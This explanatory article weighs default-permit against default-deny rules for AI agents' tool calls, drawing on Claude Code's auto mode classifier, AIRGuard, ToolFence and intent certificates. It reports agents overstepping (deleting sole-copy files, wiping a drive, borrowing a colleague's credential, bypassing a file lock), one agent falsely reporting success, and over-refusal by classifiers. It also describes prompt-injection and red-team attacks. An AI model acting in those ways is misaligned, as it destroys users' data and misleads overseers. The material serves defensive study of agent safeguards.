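# Requiring positive justification before an AI agent acts

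## Acting by default and needing a reason first

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as an AI that makes plans, works through tasks with uncertain outcomes and interacts with its environment, for instance by creating files or acting on the web. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that produces text. Text alone changes nothing on a computer, so the model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, edit a file or use an outside service.

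Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the steps in a tool call. The developer specifies which tools exist and what form a request must take. The model outputs a request with the tool's name and arguments. Separate software, on the developer's machine or on Anthropic's servers, carries out the operation and returns the result. The model then makes another request or gives a final answer. Because the model never runs anything itself, software can check each request before carrying it out.

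An agent can choose to do nothing at any step. This option, the null action, is the baseline for measuring the effects of the others. For example, the effect of deleting a file is the difference between the world with the deletion and the world without it. Doing nothing can still cause harm. If a disk fills up while an agent waits, programs that need to write to it may crash.

### Who has to make the case

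Two rules can govern whether an AI agent carries out a request. Under default-permit, the agent may take any action that no check has flagged as harmful. Default-deny allows an action only if it meets a stated condition in its favour, which may be a permission, a purpose, an expected benefit or a demonstration that the action is safe. The term "positive justification" covers all of these conditions.

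If everyone already knew which actions were acceptable, default-permit and default-deny would produce the same behaviour, because a complete list of bad actions would allow the same things as a complete list of good ones. The rules differ when nobody knows anything about an action, such as a command that appears on neither list. Under default-permit, the command runs unless someone shows that it would do harm, while under default-deny it doesn't run until someone shows a reason for it.

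Network administrators have faced this choice for decades. Fraser (1997), in *Site Security Handbook*, described a "deny all" model, in which an administrator turns off every network service and then enables the needed ones case by case, and an "allow all" model, in which everything starts on and the administrator closes security holes as they are found. Fraser called both legitimate. "Deny all" was generally more secure, but it took more work and a better understanding of the services. A site could also mix the models, with ordinary workstations under "allow all" and the mail server under "deny all". In a glossary definition, NIST, the US standards agency, couples default-deny with a requirement for a clear and timely process for adding exceptions.

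Courts have disagreed about whether a public body may act when the law neither authorises nor forbids the action. *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action?* (Mortimer, 2012) compares two lines of English and New Zealand cases on this question. In *Malone*, a 1979 case, English police had listened to a suspect's telephone calls with the Post Office's help. No law authorised the tapping, but the judge held it lawful because none forbade it. In *Fewings*, a 1995 case about a council that had ended deer hunting on its land, Mr Justice Laws said that private citizens need no "distinct and affirmative justification" for what they do, while a public body must have a positive legal basis for each action. Under the *Fewings* rule, the tapping in *Malone* would have been unlawful. Mortimer sided with *Malone*, partly out of concern that government be able to function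 effectively.

An agent that works with its user's files and passwords uses someone else's powers, so it is probably more like a public official than a private citizen. This comparison does little to determine what the agent may do, since a user can grant those powers as broadly as they like.

### Four kinds of justification

People who want a reason before an agent acts may want different things. A permission test checks only that someone entitled to authorise the action has done so. A purpose test checks that the action serves an approved aim and is not redundant to it. Suppose an agent has standing authority to send email from its user's account, and the user asks for a summary of a report. If the agent also emails the summary to a colleague, it passes the permission test but fails the purpose test, because the message serves no aim the user had.

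The reverse also happens. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks a coding agent to upload some changes, but the service rejects the agent's credential. A nearby file contains a valid credential belonging to a named colleague. The agent could finish the job with it, but would be acting under the colleague's identity without anyone's permission.

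A benefit test compares the action with the null action. Written out, an agent may take action *a* only if

E[V(*a*)] − E[V(∅)] > C(*a*)

where V is the value of the outcome to the user, E the expected value, ∅ the null action and C(*a*) the cost of acting in time and money. Risk enters through the expectation, because bad outcomes pull the average down. An agent with a search budget might spend forty dollars on paid fare databases and cut ten dollars from the price of a flight. It had permission and it served the purpose, and it left its user thirty dollars worse off.

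Finally, proof of safety means showing that the action will not cause harm. This differs from a harm screen, which blocks an action only if it looks harmful. When there is little evidence either way, a harm screen lets the action through, while a demand for proof stops it. Proof of safety is also separate from expected benefit. An urgent repair to a server's software can have a large expected benefit even though nobody can show in advance that it will break nothing. It is easy to show that listing the names of the files in a folder changes nothing, but the list may be of no use to anyone.

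Current designs combine these conditions. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, a language model gives a single verdict on whether each access request is both necessary for the user's task (a purpose test) and safe in context. The model can therefore allow a request for one task and refuse it for another. *SafeClawBench* (2026) includes a set of instructions that require an agent to check four things before each action. The action must serve the stated goal (a purpose test), use only the allowed tools (a permission test), and neither disclose anything protected nor preserve an attacker's instructions (both harm screens).

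### Freeing disk space

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some space on a nearly full disk. The agent has standing permission to inspect the disk and clear temporary files. It can also open the user's mailbox, which the user connected last month for another job. (Least privilege, the security principle that a program should hold only the powers its job needs, would have ended that access.) The agent has just scanned the disk, and it considers five actions:

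- deleting a cache, which holds copies of data that programs can fetch again
- deleting a large backup from last year
- reading the user's private mail
- scanning the disk again, though nothing has changed
- installing a well-known cleaning program

The harm screen in this example blocks irreversible data loss, data transfers off the machine and software from unknown makers. "Fail" means the test stops the action.

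| Action | Harm screen | Permission test | Purpose test | Benefit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the cache | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Delete the old backup | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Read private mail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Scan the disk again | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Install a cleaning program | Pass | Fail | Pass | Unclear |

A harm screen alone permits four of the five actions, but only deleting the cache passes every test. The purpose test would permit deleting the backup, because that may free more space than everything else combined. To illustrate the benefit test with invented figures, suppose the space is worth $20 to the user and there is a 5% chance that the backup is the only copy of files worth $2,000. The expected loss is $100, so the deletion fails. If the agent first confirms that another copy exists, the expected loss drops to almost nothing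 and the deletion passes the benefit test, though the user still has not authorised it.

Reading the mail changes nothing and sends nothing anywhere, and the agent still has the access it was granted earlier. It fails because it has nothing to do with disk space. Purpose limitation in data-protection law addresses the same concern about using access for an unrelated purpose. The second scan is relevant but useless. The cleaning program might find more to delete, but it would need broad power over the user's files, and the agent has no good estimate of that risk. Under a default-deny rule that relies on the benefit test, an unclear result counts as a no.

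Something close to the backup case has happened in testing. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy up a folder of five files, one of which held the only copy of a live service's passwords. Three of the four agents deleted that file. Such a deletion is an overeager action, meaning one that an agent takes in good faith to do the task but that goes beyond what the user authorized. The paper's formal definition also covers unauthorized reading of files in listed sensitive locations, so it could cover the private mail case if the mailbox were listed.

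A useful check has to examine the concrete command and its target, even for the task in the cache row. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, a developer asked Google's coding tool to clear a project's cache and lost the contents of an entire drive. In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the agent later attributed the loss to a command aimed at the root of the drive instead of the project folder. The request to clear the cache would have passed all four tests, but the command that ran should have failed at least three. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) applies the idea to payments. The system allows a transfer to the recipient named in the user's bill and blocks a transfer of the same amount, through the same tool, to a different account.

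### Where a rule takes effect

A developer can train a rule into the model, software outside the model can enforce it, or the law can bind the operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agent.

During training, developers reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour until the model seldom requests unwanted actions. An impact penalty, for example, lowers an agent's reward by more when the agent changes its surroundings more. Training makes unwanted actions less likely but does not rule them out, and neither do written instructions, since the model's training determines how well it follows them. Lim and Neo gave agents a task that required editing a locked file. Once the project's instructions explicitly prohibited getting around the lock, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued.

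An outside check sits between the tool call and its execution, so it can still work when the model's training fails. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that offers both defaults. In its standard mode, Claude Code denies commands and file modifications by default and asks the user to approve each one. Users accept 93% of these requests, and many stop paying close attention. Auto mode hands the approvals to a second model, the classifier, which is meant to catch dangerous actions and let the rest run. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. For shell commands and most other actions, it applies more than twenty block rules that screen for harm, and then rules about what the user intended. The intent rules return to default-deny by treating whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request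 to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

The law applies to an AI agent only through its operator, who must build the checks or be liable for the damage. It can cover agents whose developers added no checks, but it is often enforced only after the damage is done, and a fine can't undo some damage, such as the deletion of a backup.

### Wrongful blocks and misses

Any check can make two kinds of error: a wrongful block, which stops an acceptable action (a false positive), and a miss, which lets an unacceptable one through (a false negative). The wrongful-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that the check stops, and the miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through. When an action is one that nobody foresaw, default-permit can err only by a miss and default-deny only by a wrongful block.

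Auto mode shows how reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Its classifier has a fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, which wrongly blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions in ordinary use and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flags, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic measured the wrongful blocks on 10,000 real tool calls but had only 52 real overeager actions, so the 17% is a rough figure. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as covering the action.

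Wrongly blocking an action and wrongly allowing one rarely do equal harm. After a wrongful block, Claude Code usually finds another way to proceed with one retry. Wrongly allowing an action on the backup could make the user lose the files permanently.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two defaults is factual, about how many side effects (changes to the world that the task did not call for) a required reason would prevent. The answer depends on how often agents overstep in the first place. Across 900 test conversations with three models, Lim and Neo found average overeagerness scores between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. Yet the specific behaviours they were looking for appeared in 1% to 94% of conversations, depending mostly on the scenario.

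Designers also disagree about how far to trust an agent's stated reason for an action. *AgentBouncer* gives its judge the agent's explanation, on the grounds that it shows why the agent is making the tool call. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its classifier sees the request, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic's engineers added the agent's messages and the tools' output back in, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

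Overcaution is another problem. Anthropic also tried a classifier that saw only the tool calls, not the user's messages. It had the fewest misses of any version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A harm screen cannot prevent waste, since a second scan of the disk harms nobody. Purpose and benefit tests can, but they also take time and computing power, and when an action needs little of either, the check may use more than it saves. The overhead varies widely between designs. Li and colleagues put the runtime overhead of their own system at 1.63 times and that of CaMeL, an earlier defence, at 12.95 times.

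## The case for acting unless harm is detected

Supporters of default-permit argue first that agents rarely propose anything harmful. Even the cautious first stage of auto mode's classifier passed more than nine in ten of the 10,000 tool calls that Anthropic took from its employees' sessions. An agent that had to justify every call would spend effort on all of them to stop a few bad ones.

Blocking a good action also has a cost, which is easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks. Suppose a check can't tell whether an action is acceptable. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *H* the loss if a harmful action runs, and *B* the benefit the user loses if an acceptable one doesn't. Letting the action run has the lower expected loss when

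*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

Suppose one in 1,000 actions of a given kind is harmful, and wrongly blocking one wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time. The agent should then go ahead unless the possible harm exceeds about $1,000. Most searches and small edits could do far less harm than that. The harm screen exists for actions that could do far more, such as deleting a company's live database.

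*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives a lot of weight to the benefit lost when an AI doesn't help. It says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risk of overcaution is just as real as the risk of harm. Failing to help usually loses something of value, it says, though the loss is sometimes worth accepting.

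Much of the drawback of requiring justification from a coding agent is delay. Anthropic explained in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that a user can't start a large task in Claude Code's standard mode and walk away, because the agent keeps stopping for approval. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). That figure may overstate the benefit, since keener teams may have adopted auto mode first and not every pull request is useful.

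Supporters also doubt that anyone can list the useful actions in advance. A coding agent writes new commands and scripts for each job, and Askell and colleagues say more generally that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. People who have to maintain a list of permissions tend to make it too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands. Many of these permissions covered a whole programming language, which in practice lets the agent run anything. A default-deny system with such a list works like a default-permit system that doesn't screen for harm.

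An automatic check also isn't subject to fatigue. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long a session ran, while that of human testers fell. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model did the grading, and because users chose their own mode, some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of users.

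### The three tiers of auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. Anthropic described the March design as having three tiers, any of which can approve a tool call.

The first tier is a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, plus any permissions the user has already written. Auto mode suspends permissions broad enough to run arbitrary code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The second tier covers writing and editing files inside the project folder. These edits go ahead without a check because the user can review them through version control, which records each version of the files, so *H* in the inequality above is small.

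Everything else goes to the third tier, the classifier. That includes shell commands, web requests, outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and the creation of subagents (further agents that take on part of the job).

The classifier works from a fixed set of instructions with three parts that users can edit. One lists the places the user trusts, which at first means only the current code repository. Another holds the block rules, which fall into four groups:

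- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- acting on things the agent has no basis to trust, such as code from an unfamiliar repository
- skipping review or interfering with other people's work

The last part is a short list of exceptions for cases where a block rule matches but the action is benign, such as installing a software package that the project already lists.

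The classifier's instructions are to judge what a command would really do. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents, and it treats a chain of commands as a single action. It checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, then what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block that because the job might belong to somebody else.

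After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if it has no way to ask anyone. In the August version, the session falls back to manual approval, so an agent that the harm screen repeatedly blocks ends up under default-deny.

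### What the second stage trades away

The classifier's first stage gives a bare yes or no, while the second reasons step by step about the same information. With a test on data leaks added, Anthropic's error rates from March 2026 were:

| Error and test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
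| Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it can release actions but cannot block new ones. Each release either corrects a wrongful block or creates a miss. Adding the second stage can therefore only lower the wrongful-block rate and raise the miss rate.

On the real tool calls, the second stage released about 810 of roughly 850 wrongly blocked actions. On the synthetic leaks, misses rose from 18 to 57. The overeager set is much smaller, and its 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the published one.

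Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common unacceptable actions are. Suppose, for illustration, that one tool call in 1,000 is unacceptable. Over 10,000 calls, the second stage would spare the user about 810 wrongful blocks and let through about one more unacceptable action. A wrongful block usually requires only a retry, so the second stage is worthwhile if the extra unacceptable action does less damage than 810 retries. That is likely for an unwanted change to a settings file but unlikely for the loss of a database.

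Anthropic judged the result by what the user would otherwise do. Auto mode was a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action.

### Mistaking a vague request for consent

Auto mode combines the two defaults. An action can run without positive justification if no rule flags it, but the agent's own choices count as unauthorised under the intent rules.

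Anthropic's configuration guide, as it stood in October 2026, uses a harm screen to pick out the actions that need permission and a permission test to check whether the user has given it. Nothing the user says can override a "hard" block rule. A "soft" one gives way to a listed exception, or to a message from the user that directly and specifically describes the action. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, while "force-push this branch" does.

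Other parts of the system also deny by default. Any destination the user hasn't listed as trusted counts as a possible data leak. If the classifier doesn't return a usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

Most of the misses Anthropic examined in March came from this permission test, which accepted vague words as consent to a danger the classifier had recognised. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (pull request) had not mentioned a force-push. Such a request shows what result the user wants, but seldom how much damage they will accept to get it. In other cases, the classifier extended the user's earlier approval of a similar action to the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

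Subagents create a similar problem. The main agent's instructions to a subagent appear where the user's messages would normally be, so anything the main agent asked for would look like the user's request. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's real messages are still visible, and checks the subagent's history before the results come back.

### Changes since March

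The later versions are stricter about data and looser about some routine work. Anthropic says that sending code or secrets to an outside destination is now a hard block, so a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also now gets a list of a project's unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and it checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

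In March, the default rules blocked an agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that everyone works from. By October, according to Anthropic's guide, auto mode allowed pushes to any branch of the current repository. However, if a secondary branch's name suggests a live release, the classifier evaluates the push case by case. It still checks the contents of every push for problems such as exposed passwords.

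Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that got through, and Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These rates can't be compared with the March figure of 17%, because the March tests used well-meant actions that went too far, and Apollo's used deliberate attacks.

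Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through text planted in web pages and other material. None succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Auto mode accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even with permission checks switched off.

### Written norms on scope and side effects

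Developers also try to train models to judge scope well, which matters most for actions that never reach a classifier. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues say they want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. When Claude is fixing one bug and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. An unrequested repair is a side effect even when it is useful. Although the constitution warns strongly against unhelpfulness, it leans towards letting the user decide on such repairs.

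OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI announced the revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, saying that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. It had explained in March how agents should do this, by filling in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their side effects in the world.

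OpenAI's revised Model Spec warns that a model can be unhelpful by following instructions only literally. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that such a model fails to use its abilities where people need them most. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. When a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the plausible meanings, and it should check with the user if the user might not endorse the request on reflection.

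OpenAI's revision loosened one rule on side effects and added another. It moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, where they can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he also reported an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. The new root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless it has explicit instructions otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. OpenAI also added a note that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

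Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*).

### Harms that nobody foresaw

A harm screen stops only what its designers foresaw or its classifier recognises, and a default-permit system allows everything else. Auto mode has gaps of this kind. Unless a company lists its own sensitive systems, Anthropic's default rules identify them partly by name, treating any server with "prod" or "production" in its name as live. A live server called "atlas" would not match by name. In the disk example from the previous section, an agent could read the user's private mail from a file on the machine without the classifier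 checking that action, because file reads are allowed at the first tier.

The permission test does not obviously close these gaps. If the classifier follows the order in the October guide, it checks for the user's consent only after a block rule has matched. An agent could then take a harmful action that nobody asked for, as long as no rule describes it.

Supporters of default-permit can answer that a screen doesn't have to list every harmful command. Auto mode's block rules describe broad kinds of harm, such as irreversible loss, in ordinary language, so the classifier can apply them to commands it has never encountered. Apollo's second round of attacks gives this some support, since the improvements carried over to attacks Anthropic had not seen. But those attacks came from the same testers as the first set, so they may have resembled it.

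They can also point out that in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic built the set of 52 overeager actions from cases where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set could not include harms that nobody noticed, which are the harms the objection is about.

A better reply is that permission lists need foresight too. Anthropic warns that even a narrow standing permission can let a destructive command through if the command begins with the approved words and continues in a way the user didn't expect. But default-deny limits this risk to commands that match some permission, and it blocks unforeseen commands that match none, which default-permit would run.

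How much this matters depends on *H*. If an unforeseen harm is small or reversible, the user can repair it and the designers can add a rule. If it is large and permanent, even a very low probability may be too high, and a rule added afterward doesn't help the first victim. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

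## The case for requiring permission first

Security engineers worked out the main argument for default-deny long before AI agents existed. In 1975 two MIT computer scientists, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for protecting computers that many people share. Four of them bear directly on agents:

- Fail-safe defaults: access follows a default-deny rule.
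- Least privilege: programs and users hold only the powers they need.
- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object.
- Psychological acceptability: the protection is easy enough to use that people apply it correctly out of habit.

The argument for fail-safe defaults is that designers make mistakes and, in a large system, will overlook some files. Default-deny prevents anyone from opening an overlooked file, which default-permit would leave open to everybody.

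According to Saltzer and Schroeder, a faulty permission rule tends to refuse access, which is safe and quickly detected, while a faulty exclusion rule tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed. Suppose an administrator writes a rule that lets the payroll team open a salary file, but mistypes the team's name. The team can't open the file, and somebody complains the same morning. Now suppose the file is open to all staff, and the administrator tries to exclude a contractor but mistypes the contractor's name. The contractor can read the salaries, and because everyone else's work goes on as normal, nobody has a reason to look at the rule.

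The other principles address risks this argument does not cover. Least privilege limits the damage when a program with legitimate access makes an error. Complete mediation requires a system that stores an earlier approval to update it when someone's authority changes. This guards against permissions that remain after the reason for them has ended, like the mailbox access in the disk example.

One step of the argument is weaker for agents than it was for people in 1975, because users may not find out about a refusal. A person who can't open a file knows it, but a user may rely on an agent to report that it was refused. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run in which a packaging script returned an error and the agent told the user that the packaging had succeeded. An agent could misreport a refusal in the same way, so a default-deny system needs a log of refusals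 that people read.

### Why a valid credential is not enough

Ordinary access control gives a program a credential, such as a password or digital key, and checks it when the program makes a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether they may take the requested action. An agent can therefore be authenticated but not authorised to act.

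The user requests a task, the agent chooses the steps, and separate software holds the credential. This separation allows a failure that security researchers call the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with broad powers uses them for someone who has no right to the result. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call instead of relying on a broad credential it issued at the start.

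Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, give the example of an organisation that lets its agent read, create, export and delete records because staff need help with all four. A user asks for a summary of an attached document, and the document contains an instruction to export all the records. If the agent follows that instruction, it calls the export tool with a valid credential. An ordinary access check allows the call because the agent is permitted to export records, even though the user asked only for a summary.

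Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent will read. Several designs from 2026 try to stop it by checking each tool call against what the user authorised. The export call is a useful test of how these designs differ.

### Intent certificates

In Zhu and Wang's design, a gateway between the agent and its tools turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate. The certificate specifies which kinds of action the request calls for, on which records and with what effects. The gateway creates it only from the user's own message and trusted details such as the user's identity, so attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's memory cannot add anything to it.

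The gateway first removes from the agent's list every tool that the certificate doesn't cover. It then checks each call that the agent proposes. In simplified form, a call *c* is eligible under a certificate *I* only if

Rights(*c*) and Valid(*I*) and Consistent(*I*, *c*)

Rights(*c*) holds if the agent's existing permissions cover the call. Valid(*I*) holds if the certificate belongs to this user and session and has not expired or been revoked. Consistent(*I*, *c*) holds if the certificate covers the kind of action, the records it touches and its predicted effect. Since the agent's existing permissions must still cover every call, a certificate can only restrict what the agent may do, and even a mistaken one gives it no new rights.

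For the summary request, the certificate allows reading and summarising. The gateway hides the export tool from the agent and blocks the call if the agent tries to use it anyway.

This is a default-deny permission test, and partly a purpose test because the certificate depends on the current request. If the gateway can't put a limit on what a call would do, it rejects the call or prompts the user to clarify. Risky calls, even eligible ones, can become drafts that wait for a person to approve them.

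Zhu and Wang tested the design on 34 invented tasks, running each task three times with each of three models. The models wrote both the certificates and the tool calls. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, no unsafe action ran, but 40 trials (20%) left an unsafe draft for a reviewer. In 108 trials with legitimate requests, the agent completed no task outright and produced a usable draft in 36.

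Neither zero is much evidence about certificates. In a separate test with scripted calls, the underlying system ran no unsafe actions even without certificates, because it already sent risky actions for review. It also completed 43% of legitimate tasks outright with or without them. In the trials with real models, 67 of the 72 legitimate requests that produced no draft failed because the agent's call was malformed. In the scripted test, certificates most clearly reduced exposure. Every attack or ambiguous case without them left an unneeded high-risk tool visible or got an out-of-scope action accepted, and neither happened in any case with certificates that the researchers had written by hand.

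Models were much worse at writing certificates. They identified the right kind of action for 73% to 85% of test requests, but the right records for only 18% to 58%. An agent can choose the right kind of action and still get the amount wrong, as when a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent proposes one of 2,350. Inflated amounts accounted for 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts. When Zhu and Wang applied stricter limits to the recorded trials, they eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but also reduced the number of legitimate drafts from 36 to 15. They wrote the limits after seeing the failures, so new attacks might succeed more often.

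### AIRGuard

Qin and colleagues built AIRGuard on the principle that outside content may inform an agent but never authorise its actions. For each proposed call, AIRGuard identifies the type of action, its target, its expected effect and the piece of content that most directly led the agent to propose it. It judges the expected effect, not the agent's stated intentions.

AIRGuard compares each call an agent makes with a record of the agent's authority, which lists who granted it, which actions and targets it covers and when it expires. Authority can come only from the user, a trusted policy or someone's explicit consent. If the authority covers the call, a second check estimates the risk and determines whether the call can run. If the authority doesn't cover the call, AIRGuard asks the user, inspects or isolates the action, or blocks it.

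AIRGuard denies any action that no permission covers, then screens the remaining actions for harm. The harm screen can make the outcome stricter, but it cannot allow an action that lacks permission. AIRGuard also keeps a history, so it can catch an agent that reads a secret file and then sends a message to an outside server, even if each step looked acceptable alone.

In the export example, the user authorized the agent to read the document and reply. The document might describe the destination as an "audit" address, but a document cannot grant authority, so the export is still unauthorized. AIRGuard would then stop it or ask the user.

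Qin and colleagues used two test sets. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious and 50 legitimate tasks in fields such as finance, law and coding. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, which often arrive through add-on skills and helper scripts, and 50 legitimate tasks. The table shows the results without a defence and with AIRGuard.

| Model | DTAP-150: successful attacks | DTAP-150: legitimate tasks completed | AgentTrap: successful attacks | AgentTrap: legitimate tasks completed |
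|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |

The DTAP-150 results show how much the value of a permission test depends on the threat. With Sonnet, AIRGuard cut successful attacks by 6 percentage points and completed legitimate tasks by 18. Let *q* be the share of tasks that carry an attack, *H* the loss from a successful attack and *B* the value of a completed legitimate task. AIRGuard is then worth using if

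*q* × 0.06 × *H* > (1 − *q*) × 0.18 × *B*

If one task in 100 carries an attack, *H* has to be about 300 times *B*. For GPT-5.3-codex, which fell for more attacks and lost fewer tasks, the figure is about 50. An agent that handles bank transfers could easily meet either threshold, while one that tidies up notes probably wouldn't.

A correct refusal can leave the user's task unfinished, as happened in one AgentTrap case. An agent had to update a slide presentation, and the skill it was using included a script that inserted a hidden note. AIRGuard refused to run the script because the agent had authority only to read, write and respond. It also refused two attempts to read the workspace folder. The attack failed, but the agent told the user that it couldn't complete the task.

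Qin and colleagues also tested whether the software was necessary by giving GPT-5.4-mini the same policy as written instructions. On DTAP-150, the instructions reduced successful attacks only from 22% to 17%, though the model completed as many legitimate tasks as before. Enforcing the policy in software reduced successful attacks to 4%, but it also reduced completed legitimate tasks to 75%.

Of the 17 AgentTrap attacks that still succeeded against the two GPT models, 11 did so because AIRGuard didn't classify the decisive action as risky. Stronger permission tests would help with these only if they set narrower limits on the agent's authority. Otherwise, stopping such attacks still depends on the harm screen, which can miss them.

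### ToolFence

ToolFence, Li and colleagues' system for distinguishing a payment to the right account from the same payment to a different one, uses more detailed permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the effect it may have, where every sensitive value must come from and how many times the agent may use it. A model drafts these permissions from the user's request and a trusted list of tools before the agent reads any outside content.

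A monitor then checks each call using fixed rules and no model. It looks for a matching permission, compares sensitive values, such as the recipient, with their approved source, and confirms that the agent has uses left. The call runs at once if it passes and fails if a value is wrong.

When no permission covers a call in ToolFence, a separate model judges whether to grant one. It receives the user's request and a description of the missing permission, including where each sensitive value would come from. It is instructed to deny a permission that serves a goal the user didn't request, and to deny when unsure, but to allow reading unless it plainly serves a different goal. This makes ToolFence default-deny for actions that change something and fairly close to default-permit for reading.

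The summary request would not give the agent permission to export. If the agent proposed the export anyway and the call reached the judge, the judge should refuse it, because the user never asked for an export and the destination came from the document.

The case is harder when the user asks for an export to a colleague and the document supplies a different address. An intent certificate or AIRGuard would catch the change only if the record of what the user authorised included the address. ToolFence's monitor compares the two addresses directly, so it can block the call without asking a model to judge whether the document looks suspicious.

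Li and colleagues ran ToolFence on four test sets. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent, the results without and then with ToolFence were:

| Test set | Kind of attack | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions planted in outside content | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB | Planted instructions and false memories | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
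| MCPTox | Instructions hidden in tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

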